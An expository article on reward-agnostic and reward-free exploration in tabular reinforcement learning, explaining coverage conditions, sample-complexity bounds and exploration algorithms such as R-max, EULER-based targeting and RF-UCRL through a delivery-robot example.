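# Reward-agnostic exploration: collecting one dataset that serves many reward functions

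## The problem: explore first, receive the reward later

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a high total reward. At each step, the agent observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. Most formulations supply the reward from the first step. In reward-agnostic exploration, the agent first explores an environment without any reward and stores what it observes. It then receives one or more reward functions and must compute a good way of acting for each one from the stored data alone. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) gave the problem its modern form in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, trace the idea back to the R-max algorithm, which Brafman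 and Tennenholtz published in 2002.

### A robot that will get its errands later

A delivery robot works in an office building with 30 locations, which are its states, so S = 30. At each step it picks one of A = 4 actions: north, south, east or west. The outcome is partly random. For example, a door may stick, so "north" from the lobby leads to the corridor with probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the lobby with probability 0.1. The transition probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a) is the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s at step h. The robot does not know these probabilities at the start. Each episode lasts H = 20 steps, where H is called the horizon. Someone then carries the robot back to its charging dock, and a new episode begins.

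A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions, random transitions and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state, action and step, not on how the robot got there. An MDP is tabular when its states and actions are few enough to list. It is time-homogeneous when the same transition probabilities apply at every step, and time-inhomogeneous when they may differ, for example because a door locks halfway through the episode.

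A policy π gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state and step. An errand is a reward function r, which assigns a number rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1 to each state s, action a and step h. The value V(π, r) is π's average total reward per episode, so it lies between 0 and H. V⋆(r) is the highest value that any policy achieves for r. A policy is ε-optimal for r when V⋆(r) − V(π, r) ≤ ε. If an errand gives a reward of 1 for each step in the archive, and the best policy spends 12 steps there on average, then a policy that averages 11.5 steps is 0.5-optimal.

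If the robot knew the transitions, it could calculate the best policy. At step 20, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. At step 19, it is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state, and the same rule applies to each earlier step, back to step 1. This backward calculation is called dynamic programming, and the task it solves is called planning.

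The reward function enters the calculation but, as Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, it has no effect on how the environment evolves. The occupancy measure makes this separation exact. Let dₕ(s, a; π) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Then

V(π, r) = Σ dₕ(s, a; π) · rₕ(s, a),

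where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps. The policy and the transitions together determine every d, and the errand only supplies the weights. A robot that has learned the transitions accurately can therefore evaluate any policy on any errand, including errands that nobody had thought of while it was exploring.

### The two-phase protocol

The protocol of Jin and colleagues has an exploration phase and a planning phase. In the exploration phase the learner runs K episodes. For each episode k from 1 to K:

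1. The learner chooses a policy πₖ, using whatever it recorded in earlier episodes.
2. The environment draws a starting state s₁ from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know.
3. At each step h from 1 to H, the learner takes an action aₕ according to πₖ, the environment draws the next state from Pₕ(· | sₕ, aₕ), and the learner records it. No reward appears at any point.

The planning phase begins when the learner receives a reward function r. The learner must then return an ε-optimal policy for r using only the K recorded episodes.

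An unlucky run of sticking doors can mislead any learner, so the learner is required to succeed only with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user picks. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the "PAC promise", where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The sample complexity is the number of episodes K that the learner needs before the promise holds. It counts only episodes, regardless of how long they take or whether the robot spends them in useless rooms.

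Some papers describe the output a little differently. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the learner to output a set of policies instead of a dataset, and *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) defines the goal as learning the transition dynamics. The difference is small for a user with a task, since both outputs serve to plan for rewards that come later.

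Researchers give several reasons for exploring before the reward is known. Jin and colleagues note that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward function by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want, and an ordinary learning algorithm has to collect fresh data after every adjustment. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, add cases with several goals, such as a recommendation system that has to balance conflicting objectives or a robot that must be able to reach a set of destinations. Li and colleagues mention delayed feedback, as when a user reacts to a recommendation long after seeing it. Interaction also takes time and money, and Ridel and Cohen name robotic control, scientific experiments and personalized medicine as fields where the reward may still be unclear during data collection. These applications serve as motivation rather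 than tests, and Ridel and Cohen leave empirical results to future work.

Learning policies for N reward functions one after another takes N times as many episodes as learning a policy for one. For a single shared dataset, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of episodes that grows only with the logarithm of N. Reusing the data from the first reward function would not achieve this, because an algorithm that explores for one reward soon collects little data from the parts of the environment that are irrelevant to it, and those parts may matter for the next reward.

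### Three guarantees and their names

How much the dataset must deliver depends on which rewards may come later. Three guarantees recur in the literature.

| Guarantee | Reward during exploration | What holds with probability at least 1 − δ | Usual names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-aware | One reward function, available throughout | The learner returns an ε-optimal policy for that reward | Task-specific learning, best policy identification |
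| Finite-list | None | The learner returns an ε-optimal policy for each of m reward functions, which someone fixed without looking at the data | Reward-agnostic or task-agnostic exploration |
| Every-reward | None | The learner returns ε-optimal policies for all possible reward functions at once | Reward-free exploration |

The every-reward guarantee is stronger than the finite-list guarantee. Suppose the robot went north from the lobby 100 times and the door stuck 14 times, although the true rate is 10 in 100. Every estimate in the dataset contains some error of this kind. If someone wrote down an errand beforehand, its rewards were chosen independently of the errors, so the chance that the errors badly mislead the planner is small. For a short list of such errands, the sum of these chances is still small. But an adversary who has studied the data can design an errand that gives rewards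 exactly where the estimates are too optimistic. The every-reward guarantee covers even that errand, but it requires up to S times as many episodes.

The names in the last column are the usual ones, but their use varies. Li and colleagues use them as the table does, with "reward-agnostic" for a limited number of fixed rewards and "reward-free" for arbitrary, even adversarial ones. They keep the rewards hidden until exploration is over. Ridel and Cohen use the same terms, but in their version of the finite-list problem the learner has access to the class of possible rewards while it explores. This difference matters less than it seems to, because their algorithm uses only the size of the class.

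Zhang and colleagues draw the boundary differently, based on how the learner observes the reward. In their reward-free setting, the learner eventually sees the true reward function, while in their task-agnostic setting it sees only noisy samples of the reward at the places it visited. Jin and colleagues had remarked that learning the reward is typically not the statistical obstacle. This is right for a single errand, because at each step the robot faces S²A = 3,600 unknown transition probabilities and only SA = 120 unknown reward values. But Zhang and colleagues observe that N errands have SAN unknown reward values, so in this building 30 errands have as many unknown reward values as there are unknown transition probabilities. With noisy samples and an unlimited number of tasks, they list the required number of episodes as infinite.

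Other authors do not separate the terms. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write "reward-free (or reward-agnostic) exploration" as if the two were synonyms, although the book's six authors include all four people who drew the distinction in 2023. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts as reward-free a family of methods that learn a compact representation of the best policies for all rewards, which is a different line of work from provably efficient exploration. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, "agnostic" concerns the class of policies with which the learner competes, not a hidden reward. A reader comparing two results therefore has to check which rewards each one allows rather than rely on the titles.

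### Why random actions fail

The obvious way to explore without a reward is to act at random. A standard example, the combination lock, shows how badly this can go. Picture a corridor with 20 doors in a row. At each door exactly one of four actions leads through, and the other three send the robot into a dead end, where it remains until the episode is over. With A actions and H doors, a robot that picks its actions uniformly at random gets through all of them with probability

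(1/A) × (1/A) × … × (1/A) = A^(−H).

For A = 4 and H = 20, the probability is 4^(−20), or about 1 in 1.1 trillion. At one episode per second, the robot would take about 35,000 years on average to pass the last door once.

Only one random episode in 4^10, roughly a million, gets past the tenth door. A dataset of a million random episodes would therefore contain about one record from the second half of the corridor and almost certainly none from the room behind the last door. If the errand turns out to lie in that room, the dataset is useless.

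Yet the lock is easy for a robot that remembers what it has tried. It repeats the actions that have worked so far and, at the first door it has not solved, tries an action it has not tried there. The robot can make at most three mistakes at each door, so at most 60 episodes end in a dead end, and it gets through by the 61st. To do this, it needs to see where it is, but it does not need a reward.

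Observing rewards while exploring would not fix the random strategy either. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a lock with two actions to examine ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally takes a random one. (Here ε is the frequency of random actions, unrelated to the ε in ε-optimality.) The only reward is at the end of the lock, and the number of episodes the agent needs grows at least in proportion to 2^H. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), which traces the example back to Koenig and Simmons, explains why this happens in Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. If all estimates start at zero, an episode without a reward leaves them unchanged, so the agent learns nothing until it happens to guess the whole sequence that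 opens the lock.

The failure comes from the chain of dependent steps, not from randomness itself. In a bandit problem, where each decision stands alone, ε-greedy exploration is slower than the best methods but still has a useful guarantee. Many environments are easier than the lock. *Curious Explorer* (2021) includes two similar ones: a chain of up to 20 steps in which a wrong action moves the agent back one step instead of ruining the whole episode, and a lock in which two of the four actions are harmless at each step. In the second, a random policy succeeds with probability (1/2)^(d+1) at depth d, or about one in two million at depth 20. This is far better than one in a trillion, but the probability still shrinks exponentially with depth.

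### Order notation and low-regret algorithms

Sample complexity results are usually stated in order notation, because exact counts depend on constants that researchers rarely try to optimize. K = O(SAH³/ε²) means that K ≤ C · SAH³/ε² for some universal constant C that does not depend on S, A, H or ε. Ω reverses the inequality, so a lower bound of Ω(SAH³/ε²) means that no algorithm can meet its guarantee in every environment with fewer than a constant times SAH³/ε² episodes. Θ means that both the upper and lower bounds hold. A tilde, as in Õ, means that the notation also omits logarithmic factors such as log(SAH/δ).

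The notation shows how the number of exploration episodes grows, but not how many episodes an engineer should plan for. Under a bound of Õ(SAH³/ε²), halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by about four, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by about eight. Summaries of results also often leave out lower-order terms, which grow more slowly as ε shrinks but can make up most of the total at moderate ε.

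Most exploration methods build on low-regret algorithms, which come from ordinary, reward-aware learning. Regret is the sum, over all episodes so far, of the gap between the best achievable value and the value of the policy the learner used. A typical low-regret algorithm estimates the transitions from its data, adds an exploration bonus that is larger where data is scarce, and follows the policy that looks best under these inflated estimates. That policy either is good or leads somewhere unfamiliar, where the learner gains data. Chen and colleagues present algorithms of this kind whose regret after K episodes is Õ(√(SAH³K)). Dividing by K gives an average gap of about √(SAH³/K), so a policy drawn at random from the K that the learner used has an expected gap of at most ε once K reaches roughly SAH³/ε². For the lock, which has 22 states counting the dead end and the final room, this is about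 2.8 million episodes at ε = 1/2, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is many more than 61, because the bound has to hold for every environment of this size, including those with random transitions, but it is a tiny fraction of a trillion. Exploration methods use such an algorithm as a subroutine by giving it an artificial reward. For example, a reward of 1 for reaching the archive makes it learn the way there.

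### What offline reinforcement learning takes for granted

The planning phase on its own is offline reinforcement learning, also known as batch reinforcement learning, which computes a good policy from a fixed dataset when no further interaction is possible. Its guarantees depend on coverage, meaning how well the data represents the states and actions that matter. Chen and colleagues use a fairly mild coverage assumption that concerns only the optimal policy. Wherever that policy goes, its occupancy is at most C times the share of the data collected there, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to C. Earlier work often made the stronger assumption that such a bound holds for every policy at once.

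In both versions, somebody else collected the data, and the learner can't ensure that it covers enough. A year's log from a robot that only delivers mail may contain thousands of trips between the dock and the mail room but none through the basement. No algorithm can learn from that log how the basement door behaves. Jin and colleagues started from this problem. Many methods could already compute good policies from data with good coverage, but earlier work gave little guidance on how to obtain such data. Steier similarly contrasts offline learning, where the agent inherits its coverage, with reward-free exploration, where the agent puts in the effort to build coverage beforehand.

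When the reward is still unknown, meeting the milder assumption is no longer enough. For any policy that prescribes one action in each state at each step, we can define an errand that gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot takes the prescribed action and 0 otherwise. The policy is optimal for that errand, so a dataset that has to serve all errands must represent the places that any policy might lead to.

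## What the dataset must cover

The dataset must contain enough information to compute ε-optimal policies for rewards that come later. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) points out that what counts as good coverage depends on the purpose of the data. The planning phase does not need equal accuracy in every state, and no exploration method can guarantee it, because the agent controls only its actions and some states are hard to reach whatever it does.

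### Significant states

Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment of five states. The agent starts in s₀, takes one of two actions, and stays in the state it reaches for the rest of the episode. It can never reach s₄, and the best policy for reaching s₂ succeeds with probability 10⁻⁶. Even if the agent used that policy in every episode, it would need about a billion episodes to see s₂ a thousand times. But mistakes about s₂ hardly matter, because even if s₂ gave the maximum reward at every step, a policy could gain at most H from it, in one episode out of a million. For H = 20, that averages at most 0.00002 per episode.

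They call a state s δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ:

max over π of dₕ(s; π) ≥ δ,

where dₕ(s; π) is the occupancy of s summed over all actions. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the states s₁ and s₃ in the example are significant, while s₂ and s₄ are not.

The threshold δ must be low enough that errors in all the insignificant states together change a policy's expected total reward only slightly. At each step there are at most S such states, a policy is in each one with probability below δ, and a wrong prediction there changes the expected total by at most H. Over H steps, the total error is at most H²Sδ. Jin and colleagues choose δ = ε/(2SH²), so the error is at most ε/2. For the office robot with S = 30, H = 20 and ε = 1/2, the threshold is 1/48,000. At a given step, the planner can ignore any room that every policy reaches with probability below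 1/48,000.

### The coverage ratio

Let μₕ(s, a) be the probability that an exploration episode, drawn at random, is in state s and takes action a at step h. The coverage condition of Jin and colleagues requires that

dₕ(s, a; π) / μₕ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH

for every policy π, every action a and every state s that is δ-significant at step h. It has the same form as the coverage assumption in offline reinforcement learning, with 2SAH as the constant C, but it has to hold for all policies instead of only the optimal one.

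How often a state must appear in the data is proportional to how often the best policy for reaching it could get there. For the robot, 2SAH is 4,800. If some policy reaches the corridor at step 5 in every episode, then the robot must be in the corridor at step 5 and go north in at least 1 in 4,800 exploration episodes, and the same holds for the other three directions. If no policy reaches the basement at step 5 more than 1% of the time, 1 episode in 480,000 is enough for each direction.

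These seemingly small numbers come from a simple way of dividing up episodes. Suppose the learner splits its episodes evenly among SH targets, one for each state and step. If it reaches each target at least half as often as the best policy would, and picks one of the A actions at random there, the ratio is at most 2 · SH · A. The exploration algorithm of Jin and colleagues works this way.

### Why coverage is enough

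The planner estimates each transition probability by counting, so for the door that stuck 14 times in 100 attempts, P̂ₕ(lobby | lobby, north) = 0.14. Let V̂(π, r) be the value that policy π would have if these estimates were exact. The proof shows that V̂(π, r) is close to V(π, r) for every policy and every reward. The best policy in the estimated model is therefore nearly the best in the real building.

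**Step 1: write the error as a sum over transitions.** Imagine an episode whose first h transitions follow the real environment and whose remaining transitions follow the estimated model. At h = 0 its expected total reward is V̂(π, r), and at h = H it is V(π, r). Raising h by one changes the source of just one transition. If V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) is the expected reward from step h + 1 onwards in the estimated model, the effect of that change in state s with action a is

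eₕ(s, a) = Σ [P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) − Pₕ(s′ | s, a)] · V̂ₕ₊₁(s′),

summed over next states s′. Adding up the H changes gives the value-difference formula:

V̂(π, r) − V(π, r) = Σ dₕ(s, a; π) · eₕ(s, a).

The weights are the real occupancies, so an error counts in proportion to how often the policy encounters it. Suppose the corridor is worth 5 more than the lobby and the sticking door's true rate is 0.10. The door then contributes an error of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 for a policy that always goes through it at that step, and 0.1 for one that does so in half of its episodes.

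**Step 2 (insignificant states).** Since V̂ₕ₊₁ lies between 0 and H, every eₕ(s, a) is at most H. By the calculation above, the insignificant states contribute at most H²Sδ = ε/2.

**Step 3: bound the significant states.** At a single step, the weighted average of |eₕ| is at most the square root of the weighted average of eₕ². The coverage condition lets us replace the weights dₕ, which depend on the policy, with 2SAH · μₕ, which depend only on the data. N recorded episodes contain about N · μₕ(s, a) records of a given state and action, so eₕ² is at most about H²/(N · μₕ(s, a)). Multiplying by μₕ leaves H²/N. Because V̂ₕ₊₁ does not depend on the action at step h, the worst case is a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. We therefore count only one action per state, and the S states together give H²S/N.

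This estimate treats V̂ₕ₊₁ as a fixed function, but V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the reward, the policy and the data. Jin and colleagues use a concentration inequality to show that, up to a logarithmic factor, the bound H²S/N holds simultaneously for all functions with values between 0 and H. The error is therefore at most about √(2SAH · H²S/N) at one step and √(2S²AH⁵/N) over H steps. This total falls below ε/2 once N is of order H⁵S²A/ε².

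**Step 4: compare the policies.** Fix a reward r. Let π⋆ be the optimal policy in the real environment and π̂ the policy that the planner returns. Then

V(π⋆, r) − V(π̂, r) = [V(π⋆, r) − V̂(π⋆, r)] + [V̂(π⋆, r) − V̂(π̂, r)] + [V̂(π̂, r) − V(π̂, r)].

The outer brackets are evaluation errors, and the previous steps bound each by ε. The middle bracket compares two policies inside the estimated model. It is at most ε if the planner solves that model to within ε, and at most zero if the planner uses exact dynamic programming. So π̂ is 3ε-optimal. Replacing ε with ε/3 throughout the argument makes π̂ ε-optimal, but takes nine times as many episodes.

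One dataset with this property gives the guarantee for every reward because the evaluation bound holds for all rewards and the reward enters only in the last step. The H⁵ dependence comes from loose bounding, and later analyses reduced it to H³.

### A single policy that covers everything

The budget argument above uses a separate group of policies for each state and step. Ridel and Cohen show that one well-chosen policy would be enough. The set of occupancy measures that policies can produce is convex. If the robot tosses a coin before each episode to decide between two policies, its occupancy d is the average of theirs, and an ordinary policy can produce the same occupancy. That policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability dₕ(s, a)/dₕ(s).

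Within this set, let d⋆ be the occupancy measure that minimises

f(d) = −Σ log dₕ(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states, actions and steps, leaving out those that no policy can reach. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as an occupancy approaches zero, so the minimiser cannot neglect anything. To see how well it covers, take any policy π with occupancy d and move a small distance t from d⋆ towards d. By convexity the result is still a valid occupancy measure, and since d⋆ is the minimiser, f cannot go down. Its derivative at t = 0 must therefore be at least zero:

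−Σ [dₕ(s, a) − d⋆ₕ(s, a)] / d⋆ₕ(s, a) ≥ 0.

Each term d⋆/d⋆ equals 1, and there are at most SAH of them, so

Σ dₕ(s, a) / d⋆ₕ(s, a) ≤ SAH for every policy π.

All the terms are positive, so each individual ratio is also at most SAH. This is half the ratio of Jin and colleagues, and it needs no threshold for significance. The bound on the whole sum is much stronger than a bound on each term, and it allows a shorter error estimate. Suppose that the learner collects N episodes with the policy that belongs to d⋆, and that the error for each state, action and step is about one over the square root of the number of records. Then, for any policy with occupancy d,

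|V̂ − V| ≲ Σ d · √(1/(N · d⋆)) = Σ √d · √(d/(N · d⋆)) ≤ √(Σ d) · √(Σ d/(N · d⋆)) ≤ √H · √(SAH/N).

The second inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The last one holds because the occupancies sum to 1 at each step, and so to H over the episode. The right-hand side is √(SAH²/N), which equals ε when N = H²SA/ε². For the robot with ε = 1/2, that is 192,000 episodes.

This count is too low, because according to Li and colleagues, H³SA/ε² is already the minimum for a single reward that the learner knows from the start. The heuristic loses a factor of H because it ignores differences between the values of the possible next states. These values can differ by up to H, so the error is larger than one over the square root of the number of records. Multiplying every error by H would give H⁴SA/ε², which is too high because the values cannot differ that much at every step. The variances of the next-state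 values along an episode add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². Using these variances in the Cauchy–Schwarz step changes √H to H, so the error bound becomes √(SAH³/N) and the count becomes H³SA/ε².

Ridel and Cohen prove this order for the finite-list guarantee and need another factor of S for the every-reward guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the robot needs 3.8 million episodes for a finite list and 115 million for every reward. Both counts assume that a suitable exploration policy is already available. But d⋆ depends on the transitions, which the robot does not know yet, so it needs more episodes to approximate d⋆.

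### Why high entropy is not the same as coverage

Entropy is a more familiar target for exploration. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) look for a policy that makes the distribution over states as uniform as possible by maximising −Σ d(s) log d(s). This formula resembles the log-occupancy target, but it multiplies each logarithm by the occupancy, so a state that the policy almost never visits hardly affects the total. In a state with d = 10⁻⁶, a little extra occupancy raises the log-occupancy target at a rate of 1/d, or one million, but raises entropy at a rate of −log d, or about 14, apart from a constant. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) uses this −log d, for state–action pairs, as the agent's reward. Hazan and colleagues also mention an alternative, the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, which is the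 log-occupancy target applied to states. They remark that it "may be more aggressive" in forcing uniform coverage.

A building with three rooms shows the difference. The robot starts in the lobby and makes one move. The door to the mail room opens half the time, and the door to the archive opens once in 100 attempts. If a door stays shut, the robot remains in the lobby. When it tries the archive door with probability p and the mail-room door otherwise, it ends up

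- in the lobby with probability 0.5 + 0.49p,
- in the mail room with probability 0.5 − 0.5p,
- in the archive with probability 0.01p.

The sum of the three logarithms is largest at p = 0.58, which puts the robot in the archive about once in 170 episodes, compared with a best possible rate of once in 100. Entropy is largest at p = 0.067, which gives one visit in about 1,500 episodes. The mail-room door already splits the robot's time evenly between two rooms, and a third room that it can enter at most 1% of the time adds little entropy. A policy that never tries the archive door has an entropy of 0.693, against a maximum of 0.696. An algorithm that maximises entropy to within 0.01 could return this policy, and its dataset would contain nothing about the archive.

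The gap is smaller if the entropy is summed over state–action pairs at both steps. This rewards the robot for trying both doors, and the best p rises to 0.41, against 0.55 for log-occupancy. But rare pairs can still get too few samples. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) show this in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework*, using an environment with two states and two actions. The agent starts in the first state and can leave it only through one action, which works 10% of the time. The policy with the highest entropy needs 88 samples on average before every state–action pair has appeared, while the optimum is 32.

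Zhang, Cai and colleagues propose maximising Rényi entropy instead, defined as log(Σ dᵅ)/(1 − α), which approaches ordinary entropy as α approaches 1. In the same environment, this needs 47 samples at α = 0.5 and 39 at α = 0.1. They prove that the coverage ratio for δ-significant pairs is at most SAH/δ^(α/(1−α)), which is close to SAH for α near 0 and grows without limit as α approaches 1. It makes sense that small values of α work well, because dᵅ is then approximately 1 + α log d, so maximising its sum is nearly the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. The numerical example shows that ordinary entropy can do considerably worse, although the growing upper bound alone doesn't prove that it fails.

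Jin and colleagues raise a different objection, about the number of samples the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues needs to guarantee coverage. The algorithm only finds an approximate optimum, so the guarantee depends on its error. Suppose some policy reaches a state more than 4S times as often as the algorithm's policy does. Mixing in that policy with a weight of order 1/S would then improve the objective by an amount of order 1/S. If the algorithm's error is smaller than this, no such state can exist. The number of trajectories it needs grows with S²A divided by the cube of the error, which is S⁵A for an error of 1/S.

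Jin and colleagues state that a number of samples scaling with S⁵ is sufficient for one particular algorithm to optimise the average of log d(s) accurately. They do not claim that this many samples are necessary, and their objective is not entropy. Ridel and Cohen therefore overstate this result when they cite it as showing that maximum-entropy exploration requires a number of samples that scales with S⁵. Nor is the result evidence that entropy is the worse target.

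Newer algorithms maximise entropy with far fewer samples. The algorithm in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) needs Õ(H²SA/ε²) episodes, plus a lower-order term of H⁸S⁴A/ε that dominates unless ε is below 1/(H⁶S³). Since the number of episodes required for the every-reward guarantee grows with S², Tiapkin and colleagues conclude that maximising entropy is a strictly easier problem. But their ε measures the shortfall in entropy, not in reward. As the archive example shows, a dataset can have nearly maximum entropy and still contain no data from one of the rooms.

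### From average to worst-case coverage

*From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) places several coverage targets in one family. Each state–action pair has a fixed weight w for its importance, and a parameter ρ ≥ 1 sets how strongly the objective favours poorly covered pairs. If a pair has occupancy d, the gain from a little extra occupancy is (w/d)^ρ. At ρ = 1 the objective is the weighted sum of log occupancies, and at ρ = 2 it penalises the average of w/d. As ρ grows, the objective approaches the worst case, where only the pair with the largest w/d counts.

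With equal weights, a larger ρ is not safer. The table compares the family with the entropy target in the three rooms. The last column gives the largest coverage ratio, which is the highest ratio of any policy's occupancy of a room to the exploration policy's occupancy of that room.

| Target | Tries the archive door | Mail room | Archive | Largest coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of states | 6.7% | 46.6% | 0.07% | 14.9 |
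| Log-occupancy (ρ = 1) | 58% | 21.2% | 0.58% | 2.4 |
| Average of 1/d (ρ = 2) | 88% | 6.2% | 0.88% | 8.1 |
| Worst case, equal weights | 98% | 0.98% | 0.98% | 51 |
| Worst case, weighted by reachability | 50% | 25% | 0.50% | 2 |

With equal weights, the worst-case target makes visits to the mail room as rare as visits to the archive, even though the mail room is easy to reach and could matter in half of all episodes, while the archive can matter in at most 1%. Weighting each room by the highest probability with which any policy can reach it fixes this. The worst-case target then minimises the coverage ratio directly and brings it down to 2.

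But a robot in an unfamiliar building does not have these probabilities. Gu and colleagues fix the weights in advance, and their algorithm assumes known transitions and an environment that never restarts. The log-occupancy target needs no reachability weights, because dividing an occupancy by any constant only subtracts a constant from its logarithm. The best policy is therefore the same whether or not we scale each room's occupancy by its reachability. For the three rooms, the first-order condition guarantees a ratio of at most 3, and the actual value is 2.4.

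## How to explore a finite environment without a reward

The robot cannot compute the ideal exploration policy in advance, so exploration algorithms use an artificial reward to guide it towards good coverage. The algorithms differ in which reward they use and how often they change it.

Some episodes provide the records from which the planner estimates transitions, and others teach the robot how to reach the significant states. The number of episodes needed for estimation grows as 1/ε², because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The number needed for learning to reach states usually grows as 1/ε, because the threshold for significance is proportional to ε and a state that a policy reaches with probability λ turns up only about once in 1/λ episodes. This second number is a lower-order term, but it often includes high powers of S and H.

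### One artificial reward per state

The simplest artificial reward is 1 wherever the robot lacks data and 0 everywhere else. Jin and colleagues analyse a version of R-max that uses this reward. It treats a state at a given step as known once the robot has tried every action there m times. In each episode, the robot follows the policy that looks most likely to reach unknown states. It stops exploring when no policy is likely to reach one.

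Their analysis requires m to be of order SH⁸/ε² and the probability of reaching an unknown state to fall to about ε/H³. The robot can visit unknown states at most mSA times. While each episode has at least an ε/H³ chance of such a visit, using up these visits takes about mSA · H³/ε = H¹¹S²A/ε³ episodes. The number of episodes is also inversely proportional to the allowed failure probability, whereas in better algorithms it grows only with the logarithm of that inverse. R-max wastes episodes partly because it requires the same m visits everywhere. A room that the robot can enter in 1% of episodes takes 100 times as long to become known as a room that is always open, although mistakes about it matter only a hundredth as much.

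Jin and colleagues instead give each state and step its own reward:

1. For a state s and a step h, set the reward to 1 if the robot is in s at step h, and to 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is then its probability of reaching s at step h.
2. Run a low-regret algorithm called EULER on this reward for N₀ episodes, and keep all N₀ policies that it used.
3. Change each of these policies so that it picks a uniformly random action in s at step h.
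4. After doing this for all SH combinations, put the policies into one pool. For each of N further episodes, draw a policy from the pool at random and record what happens.

Only the N episodes from the last step go into the dataset. They are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as the planning guarantee requires, while the earlier episodes depend on one another.

The coverage condition requires that the policies for each target reach it, on average, at least half as often as the best policy would. If the best policy succeeds with probability λ, their average shortfall may be at most λ/2. A regret bound that does not depend on λ gives an average shortfall of about √(SAH/N₀) when the total reward is at most 1, so N₀ has to be of order SAH/λ², which is large for rarely reachable states. At the significance threshold λ = ε/(2SH²), this is of order S³AH⁵/ε² episodes for one target and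 S⁴AH⁶/ε² for all of them. Learning how to reach the states would then take S²H times as many episodes as the S²AH⁵/ε² that planning needs.

EULER, which Zanette and Brunskill published in 2019, avoids this because its regret shrinks with the optimal value. Apart from constants and logarithms, its average shortfall is

√(SAHλ/N₀) + S²AH⁴/N₀.

Both terms are small enough once N₀ is of order S²AH⁴/λ. For a room with λ = 1%, the factor 1/λ² would be 10,000, while 1/λ is only 100. The bound improves because the total reward in an episode is either 0 or 1, and a quantity that equals 1 with probability λ has a variance of at most λ. If the target is rare, the reward is almost always 0, so there is little noise to average out. At the significance threshold, the SH runs together take about S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes, and the whole algorithm needs

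Õ(H⁵S²A/ε² + H⁷S⁴A/ε).

For the office robot at ε = 1/2, the first term is 46 billion and the second is about 8 × 10¹⁵. The second is so large because each of the SH = 600 runs starts without anything the other runs learned. For example, the run for "archive at step 8" has to relearn how the doors behave after the run for "archive at step 7" has already learned it.

### Uncertainty as the reward

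Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, do without separate targets. Their algorithm, RF-UCRL, calculates how wrong its value estimates could still be and sends the robot where the possible error is largest. For each state, action and step, it computes

Eₕ(s, a) = min { H − h, (H − h) · √(2β/n) + Σ P̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) · max Eₕ₊₁(s′, b) },

where the sum runs over next states s′, the maximum is over actions b, and E is zero after the last step. Here n is the number of times the robot has taken action a in state s at step h, and β is a confidence term of order S + log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability. The part with the square root covers the error in the current transition, and the sum carries back the possible errors from later steps. Since no policy and no reward function appears in the formula, E bounds the error for all of them at once.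 This is also why β contains S: the estimate has to be accurate for the whole distribution over S next states, and not just for one known value function.

The loop is short:

1. Compute E backwards from the last step, as in dynamic programming.
2. Run one episode, taking the action with the largest E in every state.
3. Update the counts, and stop once the largest E at the starting state is at most ε/2.

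When the algorithm stops, the estimated value of every policy is within ε/2 of its true value for every reward. The best policy in the estimated model is therefore ε-optimal.

The bound follows from summing the square-root terms, which act as exploration bonuses. In every episode before the last, the expected bonuses sum to at least a constant times ε. At a single state, action and step, the bonuses over n visits are proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is about 2√n. Over T episodes, the bonuses across all states, actions and steps total at most about H²√(SATβ). Tε is therefore at most of this order, so T is at most of order H⁴SAβ/ε², or H⁴S²A/ε² when S is larger than log(1/δ), with no separate lower-order term.

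RF-UCRL closely resembles an algorithm Fiechter proposed in 1994 for learning with a single reward. Kaufmann and colleagues believe Fiechter's original confidence bound was too small to guarantee the result. Their analysis also improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε³ to 1/ε².

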